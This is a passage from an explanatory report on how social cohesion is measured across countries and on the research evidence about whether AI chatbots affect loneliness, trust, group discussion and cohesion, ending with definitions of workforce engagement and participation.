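|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Cohesion Radar | Nine attributes of social relations, connectedness and focus on the common good | 58 in the West, 36 in Asia | 34 in the West, 22 in Asia | 1989–2012 in the West, 2004–2015 in Asia | Statistical checks within each attribute, then one overall index |
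| Afrobarometer index | Trust in people and institutions, identity, fairness, equality | 5 | 19 | 2005, 2008, 2012 | One overall index, chosen on theoretical grounds |
| VALCOS | Trust in institutions, solidarity, political and sociocultural participation | 44 in 1999, 49 in 2008 | 33, then 47 | 1999, 2008 | Statistical checks, then two separate indices |
| World Values Survey dimensions | Trust in people and institutions, tolerance, belonging, respect for rules, participation, equality, common values | 14 | 16 for the full set, 41 for the two scores | 1981–2004 for the full set, 1999–2004 for the two scores | Two scores from a statistical analysis, no overall index |
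| Cohesion regimes components | Fifteen attributes, including tolerance, participation, equality and welfare policies | 19 | 32 | Around 2000 | No index |

The last two measures were meant to sort countries into types, known as regimes of cohesion, rather than rank them. In 2009 Andy Green and colleagues reported four regimes, which they called liberal, social democratic, conservative and East Asian. The regimes were clearest when they grouped countries only by institutions, such as the welfare state, and less distinct when they used only people's attitudes. Whether such regimes exist therefore depends largely on whether welfare policy counts as part of cohesion.

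Where the measures overlap, they mostly agree about which countries are cohesive, with Scandinavia near the top and Eastern Europe near the bottom. Across 26 European countries, the Radar's ranking correlates at 0.69 with one VALCOS index and 0.57 with the other. But agreement on long-standing differences, such as that between Denmark and Romania, is weak evidence that the measures would also agree on a small change within one country over five years, which is what claims about AI usually concern. VALCOS could not measure such a change, because its 1999 and 2008 versions used different questions and their scores are not comparable.

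### The nine parts of the Radar

The Radar's definition has three domains, and each consists of three sub-domains:

- Social relations are the strength of people's social networks, their trust in other people and their acceptance of different ways of life.
- Connectedness is people's identification with their society, their trust in its institutions and their perception that it is fair.
- Focus on the common good covers solidarity and helpfulness, respect for social rules, and participation in civic life.

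For each sub-domain, researchers use at least two questions from different international surveys and one indicator of another kind, such as an expert rating or an official record. Their sources include a crime victim survey and estimates of the size of the shadow economy. Each sub-domain is a reflective measure, so its indicators must correlate. The domains and the overall index are formative, so their components need not.

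Delhey and colleagues rate the Radar as the best of the five measures. All three researchers also helped write the first international Radar report, Dragolov, Ignácz and colleagues' *Social Cohesion Radar*, so they are judging their own work, but their reasons are easy to check. For instance, the Afrobarometer index and VALCOS each rely on a single survey project, so one badly translated questionnaire could distort a country's whole score.

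The Radar's international scores show only how a country compares with the other countries in the study. If AI weakened cohesion by about the same amount in all of them, their relative positions would stay the same, and the loss would be hard to see.

### Can one number describe cohesion?

The VALCOS researchers, Paul Dickes and Marie Valentova, concluded that "measuring social cohesion with one single composite indicator is not possible". They started from Bernard's scheme, which has economic, political and sociocultural domains, each with an attitudinal and a behavioural side. They left out the economic domain because data were missing and other scholars had objected to it. They then tested whether people who scored high on one part of cohesion also tended to score high on the others. The answers fell into two groups, roughly corresponding to attitudes and behaviour, with no common factor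 behind both.

Delhey and colleagues object that this test looked for a pattern among individuals, while cohesion is a property of societies. A pattern can appear at one level and not the other. Suppose that 80% of people in country A trust their institutions and 60% volunteer, while in country B 30% trust theirs and 20% volunteer. Suppose also that within each country, people who trust the institutions are no more likely to volunteer than people who don't. A test on individuals within either country would show no relationship between trust and volunteering, even though the country with more trust also has a higher rate of volunteering.

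Country-level tests have not settled the matter either. An analysis of the Radar's nine sub-domains suggested that a single factor might describe them well enough. The World Values Survey analysis of 41 countries found two weakly related dimensions, solidarity and participation. In Africa, the domains of the Afrobarometer index hardly correlate with one another, except for identity and inequality, but the index combines them anyway.

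Calling a single index "not possible" is therefore too strong, since anyone can average several numbers. But without a common factor, the average is only a formative index, so its changes depend on how its components are weighted, and it can stay the same while they change. *Mapping Social Cohesion 2025* (O'Donnell, Falkiner and Szachna, 2025) reports that the Scanlon index, which tracks cohesion in Australia, stood at 78 in 2023, 2024 and 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the share of adults with a great sense of belonging in Australia fell from 49% to 46%, while trust in government rose slightly from 2024 to 2025.

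Germany's Research Institute Social Cohesion, which runs a large survey panel, deliberately offers no overall index and lets researchers build their own. Link and colleagues count this as a shortcoming because a composite score can give policymakers a clear message from complicated findings. Separate figures are more useful for testing claims about AI. If chatbots reduced loneliness but made people less willing to help their neighbours, an index might not change, and a reader would miss both effects.

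### When inequality is part of the definition

Three of the five measures, the Afrobarometer index, the World Values Survey dimensions and the regimes components, count equality as part of cohesion, while the Radar and VALCOS do not. Whether the claim "AI raises inequality and so weakens cohesion" needs any evidence about how people treat each other can therefore depend on which measure is used.

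Suppose a cohesion index averages trust, belonging and equality, each scored from 0 to 100. AI then makes a few people in a country much richer, and the country's equality score falls from 50 to 20.

| | Trust | Belonging | Equality | Index with equality | Index without equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| After, if only inequality changes | 60 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 65 |
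| After, if people also grow closer | 70 | 75 | 20 | 55 | 72.5 |

In the middle row, trust and belonging are unchanged, but the index that includes equality falls by 10 points because higher inequality counts as lower cohesion by definition. In the last row, trust and belonging both rise, but that index still falls. Trust and belonging would have to rise by at least 30 points combined to offset the fall in equality.

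If the index leaves out equality, the same sentence is a causal claim. It predicts that trust or belonging will fall after inequality rises, and the middle row would be evidence against it.

Including equality in an index of social cohesion can also produce a misleading correlation between the two across countries. Suppose equality, trust and belonging are uncorrelated with one another and vary by the same amount from country to country. The correlation between equality and the average of all three would still be 1/√3, or about 0.58. A researcher might report this as evidence that more equal countries are more cohesive, but it would arise only because equality is a third of the index.

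The same problem can arise with other effects of AI. The Scanlon index includes happiness and satisfaction with one's finances under the heading of "worth", and it also includes perceptions of economic fairness. If many Australians lost their jobs to AI and became dissatisfied with their finances, measured cohesion would fall even if they trusted and helped each other as before. RNZ's *Does hard work make you better off?* (2026) describes a New Zealand study that reported financial stress as the biggest driver of low cohesion. To judge that finding, a reader has to know whether the study's measure of cohesion includes financial satisfaction.

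Some measures fall between the two cases. The Radar leaves out income inequality but includes people's perception that their society is fair. If people noticed that AI had made a few owners rich and thought it unfair, this sub-domain would fall. With all nine sub-domains weighted equally, a 30-point drop in perceived fairness alone would lower the overall score by about 3.3 points. The claim is not true by definition here, because people might not notice the change or might think it fair. But a fall in this sub-domain would not show that people had stopped trusting or helping one another. The Afrobarometer index includes inequality as a domain, but all five of its indicators are survey answers, so a wider income gap would affect it only if people's answers changed.

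Because the Radar's definition of cohesion leaves out inequality, studies can use it to test whether inequality affects cohesion. Researchers compared conditions in each country with its cohesion a few years later. Among Western countries, the more unequal ones were less cohesive, and inequality was related to all of the nine sub-domains except acceptance of diversity, national identification and solidarity. In Asia the pattern was an upside-down U, in which cohesion was higher in countries with moderate inequality and lower only where inequality was extreme. The same claim about AI might therefore be true of a European country but not of an Asian one.

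AI might also make countries richer. In these studies, cohesion's positive correlation with prosperity (0.75 among the Western countries and 0.63 among the Asian ones) is stronger than its negative correlation with inequality. If AI raised both average income and inequality, we could not predict from these results whether cohesion would rise or fall, because they compare different countries, and Delhey and colleagues warn against applying them to changes within a single country.

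There is a reasonable case for including inequality anyway. Rich and poor people who live in separate districts, send their children to separate schools and never meet may report high trust because each group is thinking of people like themselves. That society could count as cohesive on an index made only of attitudes. But researchers can measure the separation directly, for example by counting friendships or marriages between income groups, which keeps the inequality claim testable. Researchers who prefer the Council of Europe's definition can also publish the equality score separately, so readers can see whether anything else has changed.

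### Cohesion that excludes people

Many findings link cohesion with good outcomes. In Western countries, the correlation between cohesion and average life satisfaction ranges from 0.45 to 0.87, depending on the countries, the period and the question. Studies within the European Union found that people in more cohesive societies were happier and psychologically healthier, whether or not they were well off themselves. In Africa, a low score on the Afrobarometer index was associated with a higher probability of battles and violence against civilians. In Asia, however, the link with life satisfaction was much weaker once researchers took national income into account.

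A cohesive group can still treat outsiders badly. The urban researchers Ade Kearns and Ray Forrest pointed out in 2000 that a city may consist of close-knit neighbourhoods in conflict with each other, and that strong local ties can make the conflict worse. An extremist movement can be highly cohesive too. So one of the five questions a testable claim must answer is whose cohesion it is about.

Average trust can stay the same while a society becomes more divided. Suppose a town has two equally large communities, and residents rate their trust in members of each community from 0 to 100. At first they give 60 to their own community and 60 to the other. Ten years later they give 90 to their own and 30 to the other. Average trust is 60 both times, although trust between the communities has halved. Researchers who want to know whether AI is dividing a society should therefore report trust within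 groups and between groups separately.

Governments can also produce cohesion by force. Link and colleagues note that authoritarian regimes may use repression to build trust in the government and a sense of belonging, and results from the Asian Radar suggest that cohesion may help such regimes stay stable. If an AI censorship system removed every criticism of a government, survey answers about trust in institutions might rise. The country would then score higher on the vertical part of the Chan grid even though its citizens had less influence over the state. Cohesion and power may move in opposite directions, so evidence on cohesion cannot replace evidence on power.

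Some definitions try to exclude bad forms of cohesion. In *Scandinavia is global leader in social cohesion*, Stephan Vopel of the Bertelsmann Stiftung argued that modern societies depend on solidarity rooted in diversity rather than similarity. The Radar therefore counts acceptance of different ways of life as part of cohesion. A country that united around hostility to a minority would lose points for intolerance, although it might gain them for belonging and mutual help.

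### One index for different cultures

Counting tolerance as part of cohesion may favour some cultures over others. The Radar found that Western societies with more religious populations tended to be less cohesive (a correlation of −0.25), while those with "postmaterialist" values, which put self-expression ahead of economic security, tended to be more cohesive (0.36). Delhey and colleagues take this to suggest that a more modern culture goes with stronger cohesion. Part of the result may come from the definition, because people who value self-expression are also likely to accept different ways of life. A researcher could test this by recalculating the correlations without the tolerance sub-domain.

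Makers of regional measures have responded to such worries by changing the questions. The Asian Radar keeps the nine sub-domains but uses partly different indicators. The Afrobarometer index concentrates on relations within and between ethnic groups, because its makers regard ethnicity as the main division in African societies. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore built a version of the Radar for Southeast Asia. According to its *Southeast Asian Social Cohesion Radar 2025* (2025), existing measures took too little account of the region's ethnic, religious and linguistic diversity.

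A tailored measure may describe a region better, but its scores are hard to compare with those from elsewhere. For example, the separate Radar rankings can't show whether Thailand is more cohesive than Portugal. Researchers comparing countries that adopt AI quickly with countries that adopt it slowly need questions that mean the same thing in both. The VALCOS team tested for this statistically and found that its questions worked similarly in most of the European countries it studied. Researchers following only one country over time can use questions suited to that country, as long as they keep the questions unchanged.

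Findings also vary by region. Western research has found that democracies with more civil liberties tend to be more cohesive. The Southeast Asian study found no clear link between cohesion and type of government, according to Asia News Network's *No clear link between social cohesion and governance model in Southeast Asia* (2025). The quality of government, including freedom from corruption, seemed to matter more. With only ten countries, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

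### Scores from the years of AI

The Radar's published international scores end in 2012 for Western countries and 2015 for Asia. ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, so these scores can be a distant baseline but provide no evidence about the effects of chatbots. Delhey and colleagues expected data for 2013 to 2020 in late 2023. Klaus Boehnke, one of the three, said in Constructor University's *Study shows* that his team was still comparing European countries and that Germany ranked in the top quarter.

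National surveys are more recent, and the German version of the Radar now uses its own instead of existing international data. *Ensuring social cohesion*, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that Germany scored 61 out of 100 from late 2017 to early 2020 and 52 in 2023. The 2023 score comes from 5,004 interviews in October of that year, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Boehnke attributes the fall to a series of crises, especially the COVID-19 pandemic. Results from the state of Baden-Württemberg suggest that the decline began before chatbots came into wide use. Its score was 10 points lower in 2022 than in 2019.

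The Australian series is longer and shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The Scanlon index starts at 100 in 2007. It stood at 82 in 2018, rose to 92 during the pandemic in late 2020, and fell to 78 by 2023, where it has stayed. By 2025 it was down 4 points since 2018 but 14 points since the late-2020 peak. Most of the drop from that peak came before ChatGPT was released, so the timing doesn't fit a claim that AI caused all 14 points.

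How a survey is conducted also affects the score. In 2018 the Australian researchers ran one version of their survey by telephone and another mostly online. The telephone version produced an index of 90 and the mostly online version produced 82. O’Donnell and colleagues explain that people reported less cohesion when they did not have to speak to an interviewer. The 8-point gap, within one country and one year, is nearly as large as the whole German decline. If a researcher joined the telephone series to the online one, cohesion would appear to fall sharply when only the survey method had changed.

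Other recent surveys cannot yet show a reliable trend. RSIS interviewed 100 prominent thinkers in each of ten Southeast Asian countries in 2022, then surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each country in 2025 (RSIS, 2025). The 2025 regional average was 72.4%, but any difference from 2022 could reflect the change in who answered. New Zealand's annual survey has had only two rounds. The second, with nearly 3,000 people, found that trust in government had fallen from 42% to 39% and that the share who believed hard work would lead to a better life had fallen 7 points to 45%.

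Eurofound's *Social cohesion and inclusive participation in a polarised Europe* (2025) uses 20 years of European Social Survey data, long enough to separate a recent change from an older trend. It identifies economic instability as the main driver of political polarisation, meaning the distance between people's political views. Polarisation is related to cohesion but is not simply its opposite, since neighbours who disagree bitterly about migration may still look after each other's children. Evidence that AI polarises opinion would therefore not be enough to show that it weakens cohesion.

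Delhey and colleagues propose a version of the Radar that would reproduce its known rankings with fewer questions, so that researchers could update the scores more often and follow changes in absolute levels. To test claims about AI, researchers would also have to keep the same questions and survey method in every round and ask people how much they use AI. Without that question, they could see that a country's cohesion had changed but not whether it had changed more among the people or places that used AI most.

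## Evidence on whether AI weakens social cohesion

National surveys can record a fall in cohesion, but a claim that AI caused it also needs to explain how. Tran (2024) gives a detailed explanation in *The Generative Identity Initiative*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It followed a year of discussions with academics and people from industry and civil society, and it concerns chatbots that people use socially, whether or not a company designed them as companions.

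On this account, chatbots write so much like humans that people trust them as they would a friend, although the laws and industry standards that could justify this trust are inadequate. Trust encourages heavier use, which may replace time with other people. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, who therefore get less practice in four habits that psychologists associate with wisdom: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, seeking compromise, adapting to context and accepting uncertainty. People who show these habits more are also more likely to vote, volunteer, give blood and donate to charity, so Tran expects society to become less cohesive if the habits weaken. Each user also reads text that nobody else sees, which could leave people with fewer shared memories and deepen divisions between groups.

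| Step in the account | What researchers would have to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People trust chatbots as friends | How often users accept bad advice from a chatbot they like and from one they don't | Liking the chatbot makes no difference |
| Heavier use replaces time with people | Hours spent with chatbots and with friends, before and after use rises | Time with friends stays the same |
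| Heavy use weakens the four habits | Scores on tests of the habits, after random assignment to use a chatbot or not | Users score no lower |
| Weaker habits mean less helping and participation | Records of voting, volunteering and donations | The records do not change when the scores fall |
| Private text divides shared memory | How far people from different groups agree about the same public events | Agreement falls no faster where use is high |

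Tran describes the work as hypothesis-building, and the evidence for the later steps is thin. For instance, the link between wisdom and volunteering is a correlation. If people learn to compromise by volunteering, a chatbot that weakened the habit of compromise might not reduce volunteering. For shared memory, Tran cites an experiment on witness interviews in which a chatbot misled 36% of participants, compared with 27% for a scripted chatbot and about 22% for a survey. The experiment shows that a chatbot can give individuals false memories, but if it planted the same false detail in everyone, their memories would be wrong but more alike.

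Most of the available research covers topics narrower than social cohesion, namely companionship, trust in decisions that an AI makes, and group discussions in which AI helps people write.

### Loneliness and companionship

Loneliness is a feeling, and it is not one of the Radar's nine sub-domains. The closest is the strength of people's social networks, which depends on their ties with others. Loneliness could fall while those networks weaken, for example if someone who talks to a chatbot every evening feels less lonely but sees fewer friends.

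Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*. Those who had used AI this way had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than those who hadn't, after adjustment for other factors. For example, if 25% of those who hadn't were very lonely, 70% higher odds would mean that about 36% of those who had were very lonely.

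The survey cannot show whether loneliness leads young people to use chatbots, chatbots make them lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new city, leads to both. Another weakness is that only Kenya and South Africa had nationally representative samples. In the other 14 countries, Gallup surveyed people online without selecting them at random, as Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports.

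In the median country, 93% of young people had a close friend they saw in person. This is weak evidence that AI does not affect friendships, because Gallup interviewed people only once, so the figure has no baseline. It would also miss people who kept a close friend but saw them half as often. The quality of friendship may be a more sensitive indicator. NDTV's *More Connected, More Lonely* reports that only 41% rated their in-person friendship as high-quality, and that the share who were very lonely fell from 32% to 21% as that rating rose. For online-only friendships, the share stayed at about 33% regardless of quality.

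The definition of companionship also affects how common it appears. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) includes people who use chatbots for amusement as well as those who seek company when lonely. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the survey, 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Comparing this figure with Gallup's 33% would mean little, because the two surveys asked different people about different things.

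Randomised trials can separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people have for using one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could compare ways of using one but not the effect of using one with not using one.

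Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Whether cohesion improved or declined therefore depends on which of the two is used to measure it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, so neither is good evidence about chatbots.

The trial's March 2025 report found that voice users ended up less lonely than text users who spent as much time with the chatbot. But the version people received affected how long they used it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the more expressive voice averaged 6.16. Matching people on time spent therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. A revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

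People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This fits the claim that heavy use replaces human contact, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that something else during the month, such as a breakup, made people lonelier and they then talked to the chatbot more.

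Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, designed a trial with the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI study lacked. They planned to recruit 10,000 people in France and ask a random half to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days in early 2026, while the others carried on as usual. Their main outcomes, registered before the trial began, include life satisfaction and a loneliness score from 3 to 9. They also planned to count meals eaten alone and meetings with friends and relatives, which are closer to measures of social cohesion. The registry listed no results as of June 2026.

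If 8,000 people complete the trial, as Fréget and colleagues expect, it should usually detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the loneliness score is 2 points, that difference would be 0.12 points, about the same as one person in eight moving up one step on one of the three questions. If only half the treatment group followed the instruction, the effect on those who did would have to be twice as large for the trial to detect it.

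### Trust when an AI makes the decision

Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reported that people cooperate less when they know that an AI is deciding for someone else, which leaves everyone involved worse off. The article is based on *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,905 people played five standard economic games for real money. In each game, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player, who still received the winnings.

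| Game | What the researchers measured | When a person decided for the partner | When ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Share who handed money to the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Share who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Share who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game | Share who picked the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

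These games touch on two of the Radar's sub-domains, trust in other people and solidarity, but each result needs interpretation. In the trust game, a player could send 2 units of money, which the experimenters tripled, and the partner then decided how much to return. ChatGPT tended to return little, so players were partly right to trust it less. A fall in trust for that reason is a different problem from one caused by prejudice.

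In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated. A player who expected this would earn 8 units by betraying it and only 5 by cooperating, so less cooperation could reflect greed as easily as distrust. The stag hunt separates the two better, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns 8 units by cooperating and 5 by refusing. Such a player has no greedy reason to refuse, so the fall in cooperation from 76% to 70% is better evidence of distrust.

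Dvorak and colleagues calculated expected winnings from the choices that people and ChatGPT made. Average winnings rose in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and for both players in the ultimatum game, because ChatGPT's choices were generous enough to outweigh people's colder response to it. Winnings fell in the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular option.

The most relevant finding on generalised trust comes from games in which players could secretly let ChatGPT decide. They did so for 41% of decisions, and their partners expected it. People who could not tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT still behaved much as they did towards a person. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people trust a decision less when they know an AI made it, but not the claim that the mere possibility of AI makes people trust strangers less.

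This finding may not hold outside the experiment, which used an early version of ChatGPT and British participants who made single decisions and received no feedback. Someone who deals with a neighbour's AI assistant every week might learn whether it keeps its promises.

### Discussions in which AI helps people write

AI can also change how people talk to each other. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, placed 680 Americans in online groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one of four tools: a chat assistant, suggested conversation starters, feedback on draft comments, or ready-made replies.

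All four tools led people to write longer comments, and the conversation starters made participation more equal. But none improved readers' opinion of the discussion, and all four increased the number of "dislike" reactions. Participants in groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters found the comments less informative and lower in quality than participants in groups without AI did. Møller and colleagues also report that conversations became worse even for people who did not use the tools. With the feedback tool, however, participants' sense of sharing values with the others rose from 33.9% to 42.5%.

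Participants in groups with an AI tool also suspected that between 38% and 44% of the others were using AI. Even in groups without one, participants suspected that about 14% were. People may take their neighbours' arguments less seriously if they come to assume that AI wrote them, but the experiment did not test this.

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, found a case in which AI helped social cohesion. They recruited 711 Americans for 80 online sessions. For each session, they chose a political topic on which the participants disagreed. Participants talked in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each round. Some had no AI help, while others received AI-suggested messages that either argued firmly for the user's own view or also took account of the rest of the group's views.

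The researchers measured division by stance assortativity, which is near 1 when people are mostly grouped with those who agree with them and near 0 when opinions are mixed at random. With the AI that took account of others' views, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, significantly more than in sessions without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their opinion. The AI mostly changed who talked to whom, whereas persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion.

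The AI that argued for the user's own view had no significant effect on assortativity, but the distance in opinion between groups grew faster than in sessions without AI. Whether researchers find that this kind of assistant divides people therefore depends on which indicator they chose beforehand. Huq and colleagues had told the AI to reinforce users' views "even if it is divisive", so the result may not apply to an ordinary writing assistant.

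In additional sessions, the researchers showed participants a written instruction to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. Their messages became a little more positive, but the groups remained as divided as those without AI.

The two experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Huq's team used software to measure the tone of messages and recorded who stayed in which group, while Møller's team asked people what they thought of the comments. A polite, bland reply could keep an opponent in the group and still seem generic to everyone. The experiments also cover different parts of cohesion. Mixing with people who disagree belongs with social networks and acceptance of diversity, while the quality of public discussion is closer to civic participation. Both experiments involved strangers who met for less than an hour, whereas families and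 colleagues cannot leave a conversation so easily. Mixing is also not always good for people who have to put up with harassment.

### From individuals to a society

Even a perfect trial on individuals could give the wrong answer about a society, partly because a change in one person's behaviour also affects their friends. Suppose a village has 100 pairs of friends who each meet twice a week. One person in every pair gets a chatbot and starts cancelling one of the two meetings. Users and non-users now both see their friend once a week, so comparing them would show no difference, although the number of meetings has halved.

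The French trial should avoid this mistake, because few of its 10,000 participants are likely to be friends with each other. It could detect that chatbot users met people less often, but it would count only half of the loss, because the friends who lose the same meetings would be outside the trial. It could also overstate the loss. A friend with a free evening might join a choir and meet six new people, which the trial would not record.

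Comparing heavy and light users of AI misses some effects. In the experiment by Huq and colleagues, more than 70% of people with AI help used it for fewer than half of their messages. How much a person used it was not significantly related to how far their group's opinions moved from their own. The change came from the tone of the whole conversation, which heavy users influenced most because they wrote more. The researchers warn against assuming that effects on individuals scale up directly to groups and larger systems.

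Expectations can also change once nearly everyone uses a technology. People in the trust games gave strangers the benefit of the doubt while knowing that some might be using ChatGPT, but they might stop if almost every message came from an AI. We cannot infer what would happen if 95% of decisions went to ChatGPT from an experiment in which 41% did, or how churches, clubs and schools would respond over ten years from a four-week trial.

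### A study of whole communities

To find out whether AI weakens social cohesion, researchers would have to compare societies, or at least communities, that gained access to it at different times. Researchers made this kind of comparison with Facebook, which reached American universities one after another, by using the campuses still waiting for it as a baseline for those that already had it. Their results suggest that social media may have harmed individual well-being, according to *Opportunities and risks of large language models in psychiatry*. Because that outcome concerns individuals rather than communities, a study of cohesion would need different outcomes.

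Chatbots became available in most places at about the same time, so researchers would have to create the delay themselves. Suppose a government agreed to offer every resident of 120 towns free access to a companion chatbot. A lottery would decide whether each town received it in the first, second or third year, with 40 towns starting each year. The order would be random because towns that volunteered to go first might already be friendlier or lonelier than the rest.

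Researchers would publish their indicators before the lottery. To cover several sub-domains of cohesion, they could ask a new random sample of residents each year whether they trust people they meet for the first time, how often they saw friends in the past week, and whether they have a close friend from another community. Blood donation records would add an indicator that does not rely on self-reports. If the four indicators are independent and each has the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will appear to change by luck. The researchers should therefore name one in advance, such as trust in strangers, as the deciding indicator.

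They would also have to state how large a change would matter. The French trial's figure of 0.06 is the smallest change the study could detect, which is a different threshold. A reasonable choice might be a fall of 3 percentage points in the share of people who trust strangers, the same size as the recent fall in New Zealanders' trust in their government. Others might defend 2 points or 5, but they should do so before seeing the data.

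If researchers interviewed 400 people in each town and trust in each town drifted by about 3 points a year for unrelated reasons, the estimate after one year would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. An estimated fall of 0.5 points would then rule out a fall of 3 points and so count against the claim. An estimated fall of 2 points would show that access reduces trust, but not whether the reduction is large enough to matter. Spreading the same 48,000 interviews over only six towns would raise the margin to more than 5 points, because interviewing more people in one town does not average out that town's drift.

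The test could be weak if free access leads too few additional residents to use a chatbot. Suppose it raised the share of residents who talk to a chatbot every day from 10% to 30%. If trust changed only among the extra 20% of residents, it would have to fall by 15 points in that group to lower the town's figure by 3 points. The study would work better in places where few people already use chatbots, for example because no good one exists in the local language.

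Like the test in state legislatures, the study would miss any influence that reached every place at once, such as AI-written posts on a national social network. Slow changes would be even harder to detect. Tran's claim about shared memory might take a generation to test, and the comparison would become less useful each year as people in the waiting towns began to use chatbots.

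## Three meanings of workforce engagement

The claim that AI is disengaging the workforce could mean a fall in involvement, participation or leverage. Involvement is how workers feel about their jobs, including how absorbed they are in them. Participation is whether and how much people work. Leverage is how much others, such as employers and governments, stand to lose if people stop working. Workers with high involvement don't always have high leverage. A bored docker can help to close a port by going on strike, while a strike by devoted guides at a village museum would affect few people.

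Arguments about lost human influence need evidence about leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to neglect people once they no longer need human labour, and that could happen even to people who love their jobs. But Gallup's annual score, one of the most widely quoted figures on workforce engagement, measures involvement rather than leverage.

### Involvement

The psychologist William Kahn introduced the concept of engagement to research on work in 1990, after studying counsellors at a summer camp and the staff of an architecture firm. He defined engagement as putting oneself into a role physically, mentally and emotionally, and disengagement as holding oneself back. Both terms described moments, so a counsellor could be engaged while teaching a class and disengaged an hour later.

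Later questionnaires give each person a single score. The Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, which Wilmar Schaufeli and colleagues published in 2002, divides engagement into vigour (energy and persistence), dedication (finding the work meaningful and taking pride in it) and absorption (being so caught up that time passes quickly). The full version has 17 statements, and people rate how often each applies to them from 0 (never) to 6 (every day).

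In Gallup's questionnaire, the Q12, employees rate how far they agree with twelve statements, for example that they know what their employer expects of them, have the right equipment and have a best friend at work. Most of the statements describe conditions that might make people involved, so better equipment could raise an office's score even if nobody there found the work more interesting.

Critics say that such scales largely repeat older measures of job satisfaction. In *What is employee engagement and does it matter?* (2015), Rob Briner quotes a description of the usual survey items as "a potpourri" of satisfaction, effort and commitment. He cites a 2002 study in which the Q12 and a standard measure of job satisfaction had a correlation of 0.91, which means they shared about 83% of their variation (the square of the correlation). However, the study compared average scores for whole offices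 and factories, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers because individual differences cancel out.

The overlap is smaller in *Work engagement*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) that covers 119,420 people. Engagement had a correlation of 0.60 with job satisfaction and 0.63 with commitment to the employer, so it shared 36% of its variation with satisfaction and 40% with commitment. The remaining variation could reflect a separate concept, but some of it is random error in the answers. *Job attitudes* (2022), a review of seven common attitudes, also found moderate to strong correlations and raised concerns about how researchers measure some of the attitudes.

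Engagement scores can still be useful to managers despite this overlap. Gallup combined 736 studies and found that engagement was related to all 11 performance outcomes it examined. But a branch's success may make its staff happier, and job satisfaction might predict the same outcomes nearly as well. The overlap mainly affects what researchers can conclude about AI. If engagement scores fell in offices that adopted AI, researchers would have good evidence that staff liked their jobs less, but weaker evidence that staff had become less absorbed in them.

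Gallup's *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026) reports that 20% of employees worldwide were engaged in 2025, down from a peak of 23% in 2022. The figure had never before fallen two years in a row. According to HRD's *Global employee engagement slumps to 5-year low*, 64% were not engaged, 16% were actively disengaged, and the decline in engagement was steepest among managers. South Asia had the largest regional drop, 5 points, according to Gallup's *Global Employee Engagement Continues Decline*.

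The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but the global figures do not separate people who use AI at work from people who don't. Even if AI had caused the fall, the figures would be poor evidence that workers had lost influence. The score is still 8 points higher than in 2009, which implies that it was 12% then. If it measured workers' influence over the economy, that influence would have risen by two-thirds in 16 years, while the labour share fell in the United States. The score also covers only people who have jobs, so it does not directly measure job losses.

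### Participation

Governments measure participation every month. The labour force consists of people who have a job or are looking for one, and the participation rate is its share of the adult population. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. Together they give the share of adults in work:

employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

In November 2026, US labour force participation was 61.8% and unemployment was 4.0%, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*, so 59.3% of adults had a job. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs that month. The average private-sector working week was 34.4 hours.

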